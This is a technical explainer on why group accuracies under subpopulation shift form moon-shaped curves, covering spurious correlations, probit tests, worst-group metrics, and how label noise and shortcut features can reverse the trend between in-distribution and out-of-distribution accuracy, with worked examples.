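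A fall in minority accuracy does not always have this effect. If the minority group loses k points of accuracy for every point the majority group gains, then each point of majority gain changes ID accuracy by 0.9 − 0.1k points and OOD accuracy by 0.5 − 0.5k points. OOD accuracy falls only if k is greater than 1, and ID accuracy rises only if k is less than 9.

| Change in minority accuracy per majority point gained | Change in ID accuracy | Change in OOD accuracy |
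|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| −1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| −2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| −9 | 0 | −4.0 |

OOD accuracy falls while ID accuracy rises only in this case. If majority accuracy falls instead, ID accuracy rises only if minority accuracy gains more than nine points for each point the majority loses, and OOD accuracy then rises too.

ID accuracy rises as long as k is below s/(1 − s), where s is the majority group's share of the training data. This limit is 9 for a 90/10 mix, about 5 for OfficeHome's proportions and 2 for those of PACS. With an even training mix, the limit is 1 and ID and OOD accuracy cannot move in opposite directions, because the training and test mixes are the same.

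The arithmetic also means that a plot of OOD against ID accuracy can hide a drop in minority-group accuracy. As a moon-shaped curve approaches its low point, the minority group loses less accuracy for each point the majority group gains. Once that loss shrinks to one point, OOD accuracy stops falling, although minority accuracy is still going down. From model A to model C, minority accuracy falls by 10 points while majority accuracy rises by 20, and OOD accuracy rises at every step, so the ID–OOD plot of these models never slopes downward.

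### The probit test

Accuracies often follow a curve on raw axes but a line on probit axes, so a curve in the raw accuracies is not by itself an exception to the linear trend. Liang and colleagues therefore applied the probit transform to both group accuracies and fitted straight lines. The relation became linear on PACS, OfficeHome and Modified-CIFAR4 V2, but stayed curved on MetaShift, Waterbirds and Modified-CIFAR4 V1.

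This result shows that the moon shape isn't caused by plotting accuracy as a percentage. The probit transform preserves the order of accuracies, so it cannot turn a fall in minority accuracy into a rise. The result also suggests that rare groups alone don't break the linear trend, since the slight bend on those three datasets is expected if models follow a line on probit axes.

But the test compares accuracy on one group with accuracy on another, whereas the surveys of the linear trend compare accuracy on the training distribution with accuracy on a shifted one. In a subpopulation shift, both distributions are mixtures of the same groups, so ID and OOD accuracy are weighted averages of the same two group accuracies. Part of the correlation between them comes from this overlap. Majority-group accuracy contributes much of it, because it has 90% of the weight in ID accuracy and half the weight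 in OOD accuracy.

On probit axes, a straight line through the five invented models' majority and minority accuracies has an R² of only 0.33. A line through their ID and OOD accuracies has an R² of 0.91, higher than the 0.89 for question answering on Amazon reviews. A researcher who plotted only the ID and OOD accuracies could report a reasonable linear trend and miss that minority accuracy fell by 10 points before it recovered.

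For the rare-group datasets, it probably makes little difference whether the axes show majority and minority accuracy or ID and OOD accuracy. Suppose minority accuracy is always 0.8 probit units below majority accuracy, so that models with 50%, 84% and 98% on the majority have 21%, 58% and 90% on the minority. These models lie exactly on a line on the majority-minority plot, and on the ID-OOD plot the middle model is less than half a percentage point off the line through the other two.

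Liang and colleagues also plotted OOD against ID accuracy on raw axes and found a clear bend on the spurious datasets. Where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, no axis scaling could make the relation a rising line. Where OOD accuracy rises slowly at first and then faster, the probit transform would remove some of the bend, but the published test does not show how much would remain.

### Checks on the result

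Differences in training time cannot fully explain the curve. The 500 models include some trained for one epoch and others trained for 25, and most had converged after 10. When Liang and colleagues plotted each training length separately, the moon shape appeared at every length. However, this check compares different models at the same stage and does not follow a single model through training.

Pretraining could also have caused the moon shape, because all 500 models started from ImageNet weights. The team then trained models from scratch on Modified-CIFAR4 V1 and found the same shape.

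A third check used photos, cartoons and sketches from PACS in equal numbers. The three accuracies, plotted in three dimensions, formed a curved surface similar to the two-group curve, and the team concludes that a nonlinear relation does not require unequal group sizes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the photo and cartoon accuracies in the main PACS experiment became linear on probit axes, and the three-group result might too. The check shows that a bend can occur on raw axes with equal groups, but not that the stronger fall-and-rise pattern can occur.

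Finally, the team replaced empirical risk minimization on MetaShift with three methods designed for distribution shift. GroupDRO minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. VREx penalizes differences in loss between parts of the training data, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains the model to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every part. Models trained with each method still formed a moon shape, which suggests that the curve is not peculiar to ordinary training, at least on MetaShift. The methods could still be useful, since a method could move models to a better place on the curve without changing its shape.

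None of these checks isolates the cause of the bend. In the sweep, models at different points on the curve differ in architecture, learning rate, batch size and training length, and the spurious and rare-group datasets differ in more than the correlation. Liang and colleagues therefore also varied the strength of the correlation directly, which gives much better evidence about what causes the bend.

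No independent replication of the moon shape seems to have appeared by late 2026. *On the Nonlinear Correlation of ML Performance Across Data Subpopulations* reports the same curve, but it is an earlier workshop version by the same group. The closest later evidence is indirect and comes from *ODP-Bench* (2025), which tested methods that estimate how well models will do on shifted data. The methods failed on subpopulation shifts with strong spurious correlations, but not on PACS divided by category, which creates groups without such correlations. This matches the contrast between the two kinds of dataset, but *ODP-Bench* measured how well the methods rank models and didn't test for a curve.

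### Subpopulation shifts with a linear trend

In other studies, group accuracies have followed a line. The most direct contrast with the moon shape comes from Miller and colleagues' satellite-image experiments, where the groups are regions and accuracy on the worst region rose steadily with overall accuracy. The test images also came from later years, so more than the group proportions changed. The result shows that accuracy on a group that models classify poorly does not have to fall when overall accuracy improves.

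In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) studied a harder shift, in which every group in the test data is absent from the training data. They combined ImageNet classes into broader ones, such as "dog", and randomly split the original classes within each between training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. They built four such tasks, each with 13 to 30 broad classes.

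Standard networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy on new groups in most cases, but those that were more accurate on familiar groups were also more accurate on new ones. Human annotators saw training images from two unnamed broad classes and sorted test images between them. Their accuracy dropped only slightly when the groups were new.

Santurkar and colleagues also report that more accurate networks typically kept a larger fraction of their accuracy under the shift. This alone does not show effective robustness, because the fraction also rises along an ordinary probit baseline. Miller and colleagues describe the trends for several *BREEDS* shifts as approximately linear, and they cite an earlier test in which eight convolutional networks followed a line on a similar shift. Both samples are small, and the 13 convolutional networks in the *BREEDS* comparison are too few to rule out a moderate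 bend.

*BREEDS* is consistent with the moon shape. Its training and test data have no groups in common, so ID and OOD accuracy are not mixtures of the same group accuracies, and shared groups cannot explain the correlation between them. Because the groups were assigned at random, the designers also built in no link between a group and the wrong label. In this respect *BREEDS* resembles the rare-group datasets, where Liang and colleagues found a linear trend on probit axes.

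A spurious correlation does not always reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy either. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to classify handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. When few of the training labels were wrong, ID and OOD accuracy still rose together. As the arithmetic above shows, this can happen even if accuracy on a minority group falls somewhat.

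### Worst-group accuracy and the choice of model

In *Change is Hard*, the largest comparison of group metrics, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Their groups are usually combinations of a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds over land, so accuracy on a group that breaks a correlation is measured separately from accuracy on one that fits it.

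They distinguish four basic types of shift. In a spurious correlation, an attribute is linked to the label in training but not in testing. In attribute imbalance, some attributes are rare, as in the rare-group datasets above. In class imbalance, some labels are rare, and in attribute generalization, some attributes are missing from training, as in *BREEDS*. When group labels were unavailable, existing algorithms improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but brought little gain for attribute imbalance and none for attribute generalization. These results are independent evidence that spurious correlations and rare groups are different problems, though they concern how well remedies work, not the shape of a curve.

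Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy rises linearly with adjusted accuracy, which counts every group equally. The two tend to rise together because worst-group accuracy is part of adjusted accuracy, so this trend is compatible with the moon shape. With two groups, adjusted accuracy is the OOD accuracy in the invented table. Across the table's five models, it has a correlation of 0.76 with minority accuracy, even though the models lie on a moon-shaped curve. A test of the moon shape would compare worst-group accuracy with accuracy on the majority group or on the training mix.

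On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy also had lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show disease. A model that flags 60 of them and 20 healthy ones finds 60% of the diseased X-rays with 75% precision. A model that flags 90 diseased and 90 healthy X-rays finds 90%, but its precision is only 50%. Yang and colleagues call this pattern "accuracy on the inverse line". It is a trade-off between two measures on the same test data, not a fall in OOD accuracy as ID accuracy rises.

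Their experiment on model selection is more relevant to Liang and colleagues' practical warning. For models trained with many methods, they used various validation scores to decide when to stop training. They then measured how much lower worst-group accuracy was under each stopping rule than if training had stopped when that accuracy was highest. The table gives the average drop for two of the rules.

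| Dataset | Loss when stopping at highest overall accuracy | Loss when stopping at highest worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 18.6 points | 5.0 points |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 30.9 points | 0.4 points |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 13.7 points | 3.2 points |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 5.1 points | 0.9 points |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 19.9 points | 0.1 points |
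| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Average | 15.0 points | 1.8 points |

The losses varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 24.9 points on CheXpert under the first rule. Even so, overall accuracy was clearly a poor guide on most of these datasets. Worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, was much better and requires no group labels. Its success suggests that rare classes caused much of the losses, and a moon-shaped curve is not needed to explain losses of that kind. When few patients die, for instance, a model that predicts survival for almost everyone has high overall accuracy but misses most of the deaths.

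MetaShift, the only dataset in the table that Liang and colleagues also used, had the smallest loss from choosing by overall accuracy, at 1.9 points. The two studies define its groups differently, so this is not a direct test of the curve. But one would expect a small loss if the models with the highest overall accuracy are already past the turning point, where accuracy on both groups improves together. Choosing by overall accuracy is riskiest when every available model is still on the falling stretch, and one cannot tell from overall accuracy alone where that stretch ends. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting the candidates' accuracies on each group before choosing, which requires group labels for at least some of the test data.

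## Why the curve bends

To test whether a spurious correlation causes the moon shape, Liang and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation within one dataset. They also proposed two explanations for the result, one based on a simulation and the other on a formula for the accuracy gap between groups, but both are much weaker than the experiment.

### Strengthening the correlation

The experiment used the air-or-land task of Modified-CIFAR4 V1. Each of the four training sets had 10,000 images, split evenly between the two labels, with 6,000 showing vehicles and 4,000 showing animals. The sets differed only in how strongly the air-or-land label correlated with whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal. The test images were the same for all four. The curve bent more as this correlation increased.

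With these totals fixed, a training set with n airplanes must have 6,000 − n cars, 5,000 − n birds and n − 1,000 horses. The table gives examples that fit the totals, though they are not necessarily the four sets in the experiment. The last column is the share of air images that show vehicles minus the share of land images that do.

| Airplanes | Cars | Birds | Horses | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
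| 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.40 |
| 4,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 3,500 | 0.60 |
| 4,900 | 1,100 | 100 | 3,900 | 0.76 |

The design rules out several other causes of the extra bend, including the amount of training data, group and class sizes, and the choice of test images. Liang and colleagues write in their abstract that spurious correlation "causally" influences the curve, and the experiment supports that claim for this dataset.

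However, a stronger correlation also means fewer birds and cars. The number of birds falls the most in proportion, because there are always 1,000 fewer birds than cars. A model that has seen only 100 birds might do badly on birds even if it never learned to associate animals with land.

Modified-CIFAR4 V2 is some evidence that the rarity of birds doesn't fully explain the bend. It has only 500 animals in total, so birds are rare in it too, but the label does not depend on the group, and its curve straightens on probit axes. The comparison is imperfect because V2 has half as many training images and its horses are also rare. Still, it suggests that a shortage of birds matters mainly when horses are plentiful, which makes "animal" a useful clue for "land".

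### A formula for the accuracy gap

To explain the result, Liang and colleagues derived a formula for the difference between a model's accuracies on the two groups. Let Y be the label, 1 or 0, and let Z be the group, with Z = 1 for the majority. Let π₁ be the share of positive examples (Y = 1) that belong to the majority, and π₀ the share of negative examples that do. The difference |π₁ − π₀|, shown in the table's last column, measures the strength of the correlation.

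The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the model labels correctly, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the same share for negatives. The derivation assumes that, once the label is known, the image carries no information about the group. The model then has the same TPR in both groups, and the same TNR. Its accuracy on group z is a weighted average of the two rates:

acc(z) = TPR · P(Y=1 | Z=z) + TNR · P(Y=0 | Z=z)

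Subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's gives

gap = |P(Y=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1 | Z=0)| · |TPR − TNR|

By Bayes' theorem, P(Y=1 | Z=1) is π₁P(Y=1)/P(Z=1), and P(Y=1 | Z=0) is (1 − π₁)P(Y=1)/P(Z=0). Putting the difference over a common denominator, and using P(Z=0) = 1 − π₁ + (π₁ − π₀)P(Y=0), leaves

gap = [P(Y=1)P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1)P(Z=0))] · |π₁ − π₀| · |TPR − TNR|

If half the examples are positive and 60% belong to the majority, the bracket is 0.25/0.24, or about 1.04. With a correlation of 0.6 and rates of 95% and 75%, the gap would then be about 12.5 points.

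Under this assumption, the gap arises because the model is more accurate on one label than the other and one group contains more of that label, not because the model uses shortcuts. If the model is equally accurate on both labels, there is no gap, however strong the correlation is.

Liang and colleagues cite their experiment as support for the formula because the gap grew along with |π₁ − π₀|. But they changed the correlation only in the training data, whereas the formula describes the data on which accuracy is measured. The test images were fixed, so the formula's first two factors were too. The gap could then grow only if |TPR − TNR| grew, which the formula does not explain, or if the assumption is false.

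### Moving along one ROC curve

The formula applies to one model at a time, so Liang and colleagues use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to explain a curve made of many models. Many classifiers score each example and call it positive if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the TPR and lowers the TNR, and the ROC curve shows every combination that one set of scores allows. If different models behave like different thresholds on the same scores, |TPR − TNR| changes nonlinearly from model to model, and so does the gap. The team describes this setting as simplified and notes that real models may not share an ROC curve.

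Suppose 90% of the majority group and 10% of the minority group are positive. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. Lowering the threshold by t from the midpoint gives TPR = Φ(1 + t) and TNR = Φ(1 − t).

| Threshold lowered by | TPR | TNR | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
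| 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 91% | 72% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 93% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 31% | 93% | 38% |

The relation is nonlinear. The first half-step lowers the minority group's accuracy by 12 points and raises the majority's by 7, while the second lowers the minority's by 17 points and raises the majority's by only 2. Majority accuracy peaks at t of about 1.1, and beyond that accuracy falls for both groups.

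But this curve bends the opposite way from those in the published plots. From the top of the table to the bottom, minority accuracy falls by more for each point the majority gains. In the published plots, minority accuracy falls to a low point and then rises as majority accuracy continues to improve.

Mixing two classifiers at random shows the same mismatch. Choosing between the thresholds t = 0 and t = 1 by a fair coin flip gives 88.5% accuracy on the majority and about 69% on the minority. A single threshold with the same majority accuracy reaches about 78% on the minority. The ROC curve therefore lies above the mixture, whereas the trained models in the published plots lie below their mixtures.

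An ROC curve bulges outward whenever a higher score always means a higher chance of being positive. Each group's accuracy is a weighted average of the true positive and true negative rates, so the plot of group accuracies bulges too. Badly ordered scores can dent the curve, but we have no reason from this argument to expect hundreds of models to have one large dent in the same place.

Models on several ROC curves could produce the published shape. Suppose the label shares are the same, and the class scores are 1 standard deviation apart for a weak model, 1.5 for a better one and 4 for a strong one. If the weak model's threshold is at the midpoint and the other two thresholds are 1 standard deviation below it, the majority and minority accuracies are 69% and 69% for the weak model, 90% and 46% for the better one, and 98% and 86% for the strong one, so minority accuracy falls and then recovers.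 But this requires the better models to favour positives, and there is no obvious reason they would, because the training sets in the experiment had equal numbers of both labels.

### When the image reveals the group

The assumption that the image contains no further information about the group is false in Waterbirds by design, because the group is the background, which is visible in the image. The groups are also visible in MetaShift, where they are indoor and outdoor scenes, and in Modified-CIFAR4, where they are vehicles and animals.

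Published accuracies confirm that trained models use this information. Under the assumption, a model would recognize waterbirds equally well over land and over water. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports an ordinary model, stopped early in training, with 93.8% average accuracy but 6.7% on its worst combination of bird and background. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training data. If the model had recognized only 6.7% of all waterbirds, its average could not have exceeded about 78%, even if it had classified every landbird correctly. If its worst combination involved landbirds, the limit would be even lower.

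The formula therefore leaves out the model's ability to detect and use the misleading feature, which is what makes a spurious correlation harmful. For this reason, it does not explain the curves on these three datasets. Its arithmetic is still correct for groups that cannot be identified from the image, and it shows that a gap between groups can arise without any shortcut.

### The simulation

The second explanation does let the model see the misleading feature. Liang and colleagues adapted a design by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1, and two lists of numbers:

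core features ~ N(y, σ_core²)

spurious features ~ N(a, σ_spu²)

The core features depend only on the label y, and the spurious features only on the attribute a. With σ_core at 10 and σ_spu at 1, each core feature is much noisier than each spurious one. In the majority group a equals y, and in the minority group a is the opposite of y. Logistic regression models trained with varied settings on 3,000 examples again produced a moon shape.

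The curve bent more when the correlation was strengthened, either by raising the number of spurious features from 10 to 50, alongside 100 core features, or by raising the majority's share of the data from 50% to 90%. Adding spurious features makes the attribute easier to read from the data without changing how often it agrees with the label, so the bend depends on more than that agreement.

With a linear classifier, it is possible to see how such a curve could arise. Let c be the average push that the core features give toward the right label, measured in standard deviations of the total score, and let s be the push that the spurious features give toward the attribute. With the threshold at zero, the two pushes add up in the majority group and oppose each other in the minority group:

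majority accuracy = Φ(c + s)

minority accuracy = Φ(c − s)

Majority accuracy rises whenever c + s grows. Minority accuracy falls while s grows faster than c, and rises once c grows faster. The models in this table are invented.

| Core push c | Spurious push s | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 76% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 92% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 99% | 42% |
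| 1.8 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 79% |

The ROC argument cannot explain this fall and rise, which requires only that models learn the spurious features before the core ones.

When Liang and colleagues plotted only the simulated models that had finished training, the moon shape disappeared. These models clustered in the top right corner, with accuracies near 100% on both groups. The simulated curve therefore seems to consist of models that have not finished learning. On the image datasets, by contrast, the curve persisted after most models had converged.

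How close the finished models get to that corner depends on how much information the core features carry. The largest possible value of c is one tenth of the square root of the number of core features. With 100 core features, c is at most 1, and no classifier can exceed 84% accuracy on both groups. Reaching 99% on both would take at least about 540 core features. Photographs might also contain too little easily learned core information for models to reach the corner, but the simulation doesn't test this.

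Sagawa and colleagues provide better causal evidence in data of this kind, because they also removed the spurious signal. They compared small and large models trained with extra weight on the minority groups. Larger models had lower average error, but error on the worst group rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for very large ones. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the team replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, or when the majority and minority groups were equal in size.

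These experiments show that a spurious feature can make models better on average and worse on a minority group. They do not directly explain the moon shape under ordinary training, because models of every size did badly on the worst group without the extra weighting.

### Two definitions of the majority group

"Majority" also means different things in the simulation and the image experiments. In the simulation, it means the examples whose spurious attribute matches the label, while in the image experiments it means all the examples from one context.

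The standard version of Waterbirds shows how much the choice matters. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the dataset's training images as 3,498 landbirds over land, 184 landbirds over water, 56 waterbirds over land and 1,057 waterbirds over water. In the test set, half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds appear over each background. The last column gives the test accuracy of a hypothetical model that uses only the background.

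| Definition | Group | Training images | Accuracy of background-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By match | Bird fits background | 4,555 | 100% |
| By match | Bird does not fit background | 240 | 0% |
| By context | Land background | 3,554 | 78% |
| By context | Water background | 1,241 | 22% |

When the groups are defined by whether the background matches the class, the accuracy gap between them directly measures reliance on the background. Trained networks can come close to relying on it entirely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports some that had nearly perfect accuracy on the matching groups and failed almost completely on the others.

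When the groups are defined by context, the gap depends on the mix of birds in the test set. The background-only model scores 78% over land only because 78% of the test birds are landbirds. With equal numbers of each bird, it would score 50% over both backgrounds, and there would be no gap. If the test groups had the same mix as the training set, it would score 98% over land and 85% over water.

Which group is the majority can depend on the definition. Land backgrounds outnumber water backgrounds by almost three to one in the standard training set, but Liang and colleagues call water the majority context. In their version, 80% of each kind of bird appears over its usual background, so water can be more common only if waterbirds outnumber landbirds.

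The simulation's explanation does not carry over directly to the published image plots. Under the match definition, a model that starts to use the shortcut must lose accuracy on the minority. Under the context definition, the shortcut works on some images in each group and fails on others, so accuracy on both groups might rise together. For accuracy to fall in only one group, the groups must differ in some other way.

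Modified-CIFAR4 has 4,500 airplanes, 1,500 cars, 500 birds and 3,500 horses. The shortcut "vehicles fly, animals don't" fails on cars and birds, but a model has three times as many cars as birds to learn from. It might therefore correct its mistakes on cars first, so accuracy on vehicles would rise while accuracy on animals stayed low. Plotting accuracy separately for the four classes would be an easy way to check this possible explanation.

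### The order in which networks learn features

The account based on c and s depends on models learning the spurious feature first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small neural network. Each input is a list of numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network must learn to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in the majority group and the opposite of the label in the minority group, which makes up a share λ of the data.

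The shortcut's weight grows exponentially from early in training, while the weights for the real rule barely change. Once the network classifies the majority examples correctly with confidence, they contribute little to the loss, and learning slows. If λ is small enough relative to the number of inputs, the network stays in this state. Its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even after enough training that it would have learned the rule without the shortcut.

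When the minority group is larger, its examples, which the network still gets wrong, can come to dominate the loss and push the network away from the shortcut. In simulations with 100 inputs and a weak enough correlation, several neurons learned the real rule after about 500 training steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

This gives a fall and a rise in minority accuracy without any change of threshold. It also suggests why a stronger correlation would deepen the bend. In a simplified version with one neuron, the real rule starts to grow at the rate

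R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

R is about 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the data and 0.09 when it makes up 1%. The network would rely on the shortcut for more than four times as long at 1%, so a sample of partly trained models would include more with high majority accuracy and very low minority accuracy.

The proof covers only the extreme case in which the minority's share shrinks toward zero. For weaker correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their evidence as preliminary. *Complexity Matters* (2024), an earlier study of synthetic data, found the same order of learning. In both studies, the network kept the spurious feature after learning the real one.

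Learning order is the most promising explanation so far, but it describes one network over time, while the moon shape compares hundreds of finished networks. Liang and colleagues found the shape even among models trained for the same number of epochs. Learning order could still play a part, because the models' learning rates differed by a factor of 100, and a model with a low rate can be at a much earlier stage after the same number of epochs. The curve is harder to explain at 25 epochs, when most of the models had long since stopped improving. Some settings may leave a network permanently reliant on the shortcut. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual networks through training and measure their accuracy on every combination of label and context.

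## How label noise and shortcut features reverse the trend

Along part of the moon-shaped curve, models that do better on one group do worse on another. ID and OOD accuracy over whole test sets can also move in opposite directions, which is called an inverse trend. Researchers have produced inverse trends by combining wrong training labels with features that become misleading after the shift, and have also found some in existing datasets.

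### Memorizing wrong labels

Label noise means that some training examples have wrong labels. Large networks can still reach 100% accuracy on the training set by memorizing the wrong labels. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show how this memorization can reverse the trend. They divide the input into signal features, which determine the true label, and nuisance features, which are unrelated to it.

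Signal features point to a mislabelled example's true label, so a model can fit the wrong label only by putting weight on nuisance features, whose chance values distinguish that example from others. This does little harm to accuracy on new ID data, where the nuisance features raise the model's score about as often as they lower it and their effects mostly cancel out. But if a shift moves many of these features against the model's weights, their effects add up.

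Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 nuisance features, and each feature has variance 0.1. On ID data, these features typically move the score up or down by about 0.3. A shift that moves each feature by 0.25 against its weight lowers the score by 2.5. With 400 such features, the typical random movement would double, while the drop caused by the shift would quadruple.

The team's theorem makes this precise for a linear classifier that labels an example positive when its score is above zero. The shift adds an independent random amount, with spread σ, to each nuisance feature and leaves the signal features alone. If the classifier uses m nuisance features, the theorem requires that:

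- the weights on those features all have sizes between τ and M, where τ is above zero;
- the shift pushes the features toward a lower score by at least γ on average, counting features with larger weights more;
- no positive example has a score above C, where C is at most mτγ.

The shift then turns a correctly labelled positive example into an error with probability at least

1 − exp(−(mτγ − C)² / (2mσ²M²))

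With τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.3 and C = 1, this lower bound is about 16% for 50 nuisance features and 96% for 100. A more general version allows some examples to have high scores, and the guaranteed error then depends on the share of examples with low scores.

The theorem concerns one model's OOD error and does not by itself imply an inverse trend, which also requires models with higher ID accuracy to rely more on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues show an inverse trend in a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, where they compare clean labels with labels that are 20% wrong. Larger training sets raised ID accuracy in both cases, but raised OOD accuracy only when the labels were clean and lowered it when they were noisy. At a fixed noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorize, about 120 in 600 examples compared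 with 60 in 300.

However, the team simulated a different shift for each model. After training a model, they moved the nuisance features by 0.25 against the signs of its weights. The surveys of trained models test every model on the same shifted data, and the Gaussian theorem assumes a shift unrelated to the classifier. When the team varied the angle between the shift and the worst direction for the model, the trend was negative below 45 degrees and became positive toward 90. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is almost always within about 10 degrees of perpendicular to the worst one. Memorized noise alone is therefore unlikely to reverse the trend under a natural shift. Shortcuts make it more plausible that a shift would point in a harmful direction, because many models learn the same shortcut and one shift can make it fail for all of them.

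### Which conditions the reversal needs

The team tested shortcuts in images with Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. They trained networks of widths from 16 to 2,048 until the networks fitted every training label. The trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was positive at low label-noise rates and negative at higher ones.

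The second experiment used FMoW-CS, a version of the satellite-image data that links world region to label. The team kept five classes, made 90% of the training images follow a fixed pairing of region and label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. They fine-tuned about 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay, and measured OOD accuracy on the ordinary test set of later images. The table, which includes the angle test from the simulation, shows how the trend changed when one condition was missing.

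| Missing condition | Data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | FMoW-CS | Negative |
| Label noise | FMoW-CS | Positive |
| Complete memorization of the noisy labels | FMoW-CS | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| Link between region and label | Satellite images with noisy labels | Close to zero |
| Shift aligned against the model | Simulation | Positive |

Removing the label noise, or stopping the networks from fully memorizing it, restored the positive trend. Removing the shortcut feature ended the inverse trend but did not restore the positive one, so memorized noise seems to weaken the positive trend even when it doesn't reverse it.

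The memorization comparison is less controlled than the noise comparison because the networks that did not fit every label had stopped early, had stronger regularization or were narrower, and any of these could affect OOD accuracy other than through memorization. A corruption rate of 0.5 is also far higher than one would expect in a curated benchmark. Miller and colleagues found a very tight positive trend on satellite images from the same source, with the original labels and no added link between region and label.

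### Why noise makes a shortcut more attractive

Label noise also affects how much a model relies on a shortcut in the first place. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse this by comparing two linear classifiers. One uses the core features, which always predict the true label, and the other uses a shortcut that agrees with the true label in a share p of the training data. Both must memorize any training example that their features get wrong. With n examples and a noise rate of η, the numbers to memorize are

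core classifier: nη

shortcut classifier: n(1 − p + (2p − 1)η)

The shortcut classifier has to memorize n(1 − p)(1 − 2η) more examples than the core classifier, where n is the number of training examples, p is the fraction on which the shortcut works, and η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With 1,000 examples and a shortcut that works 99% of the time, the core classifier memorizes no examples when the labels are clean, and the shortcut classifier memorizes 10. With 25% label noise, the core classifier memorizes 250 and the shortcut classifier 255. The difference falls from 10 to 5 because some of the examples that break the shortcut now have wrong labels that fit it.

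Ordinary training tends to favour solutions with small weights, and each memorized example makes the weights larger. If the core features need larger weights than the shortcut does, the shortcut's only disadvantage is that the model must memorize more examples when it relies on it, and noise reduces that disadvantage. The comparison covers only the two extremes, and Qiao and Low acknowledge that a trained model will probably mix both kinds of feature.

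The difference grows with n, so more data should favour the core features. In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data did reduce errors on both majority and minority groups despite the noise. Only the shortcut fails in their setting, and the nuisance features behave as they did in training. The simulation by Sanyal and colleagues gave the opposite result because its shift targeted the weights used for memorization. Whether more noisy data helps therefore depends on what the shift changes.

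Qiao and Low also added 10% label noise to two photograph datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare in the dataset. Qiao and Low compared ordinary training with GroupDRO, IRM, V-REx and mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy. When the groups were known, every method could use the group labels.

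| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean labels | Ordinary training, 10% noise | Best other method, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, groups known | 86.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Waterbirds, groups unknown | 81.5% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| CelebA, groups known | 88.1% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| CelebA, groups unknown | 71.7% | 65.4% | 69.9% |

Label noise lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 to 25 points under ordinary training. The results don't establish an inverse trend, because they don't include in-distribution accuracy and some of the loss may affect every group. On Colored MNIST, IRM and V-REx were much more robust to the noise than ordinary training was, but no method was consistently better on the photographs.

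Qiao and Low conjecture that the damage from shortcuts is often milder in practice. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorize noise. The shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the right feature. In CelebA, for example, gender (the shortcut) may be harder to recognize than hair colour (the right feature).

### Shortcuts without wrong labels

A shortcut can reverse the trend without any labelling mistakes if the core features do not fully determine the label. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove this for linear regression in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Their theorem gives conditions under which adding a spurious feature lowers a model's ID error but raises its OOD error.

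For example, suppose the outcome is y = x + e, where x is the core feature, e is unpredictable from x, and both have variance 1. The shortcut is s = y + αu, where u is random noise of variance 1 and α depends on the distribution. Predicting y from x alone gives a mean squared error of 1 for any α. If α is 0.5 in training, the best linear model predicts x + 0.8(s − x), and its ID error is 0.2. If α rises to 2 after the shift, the same model's error rises to 2.6.

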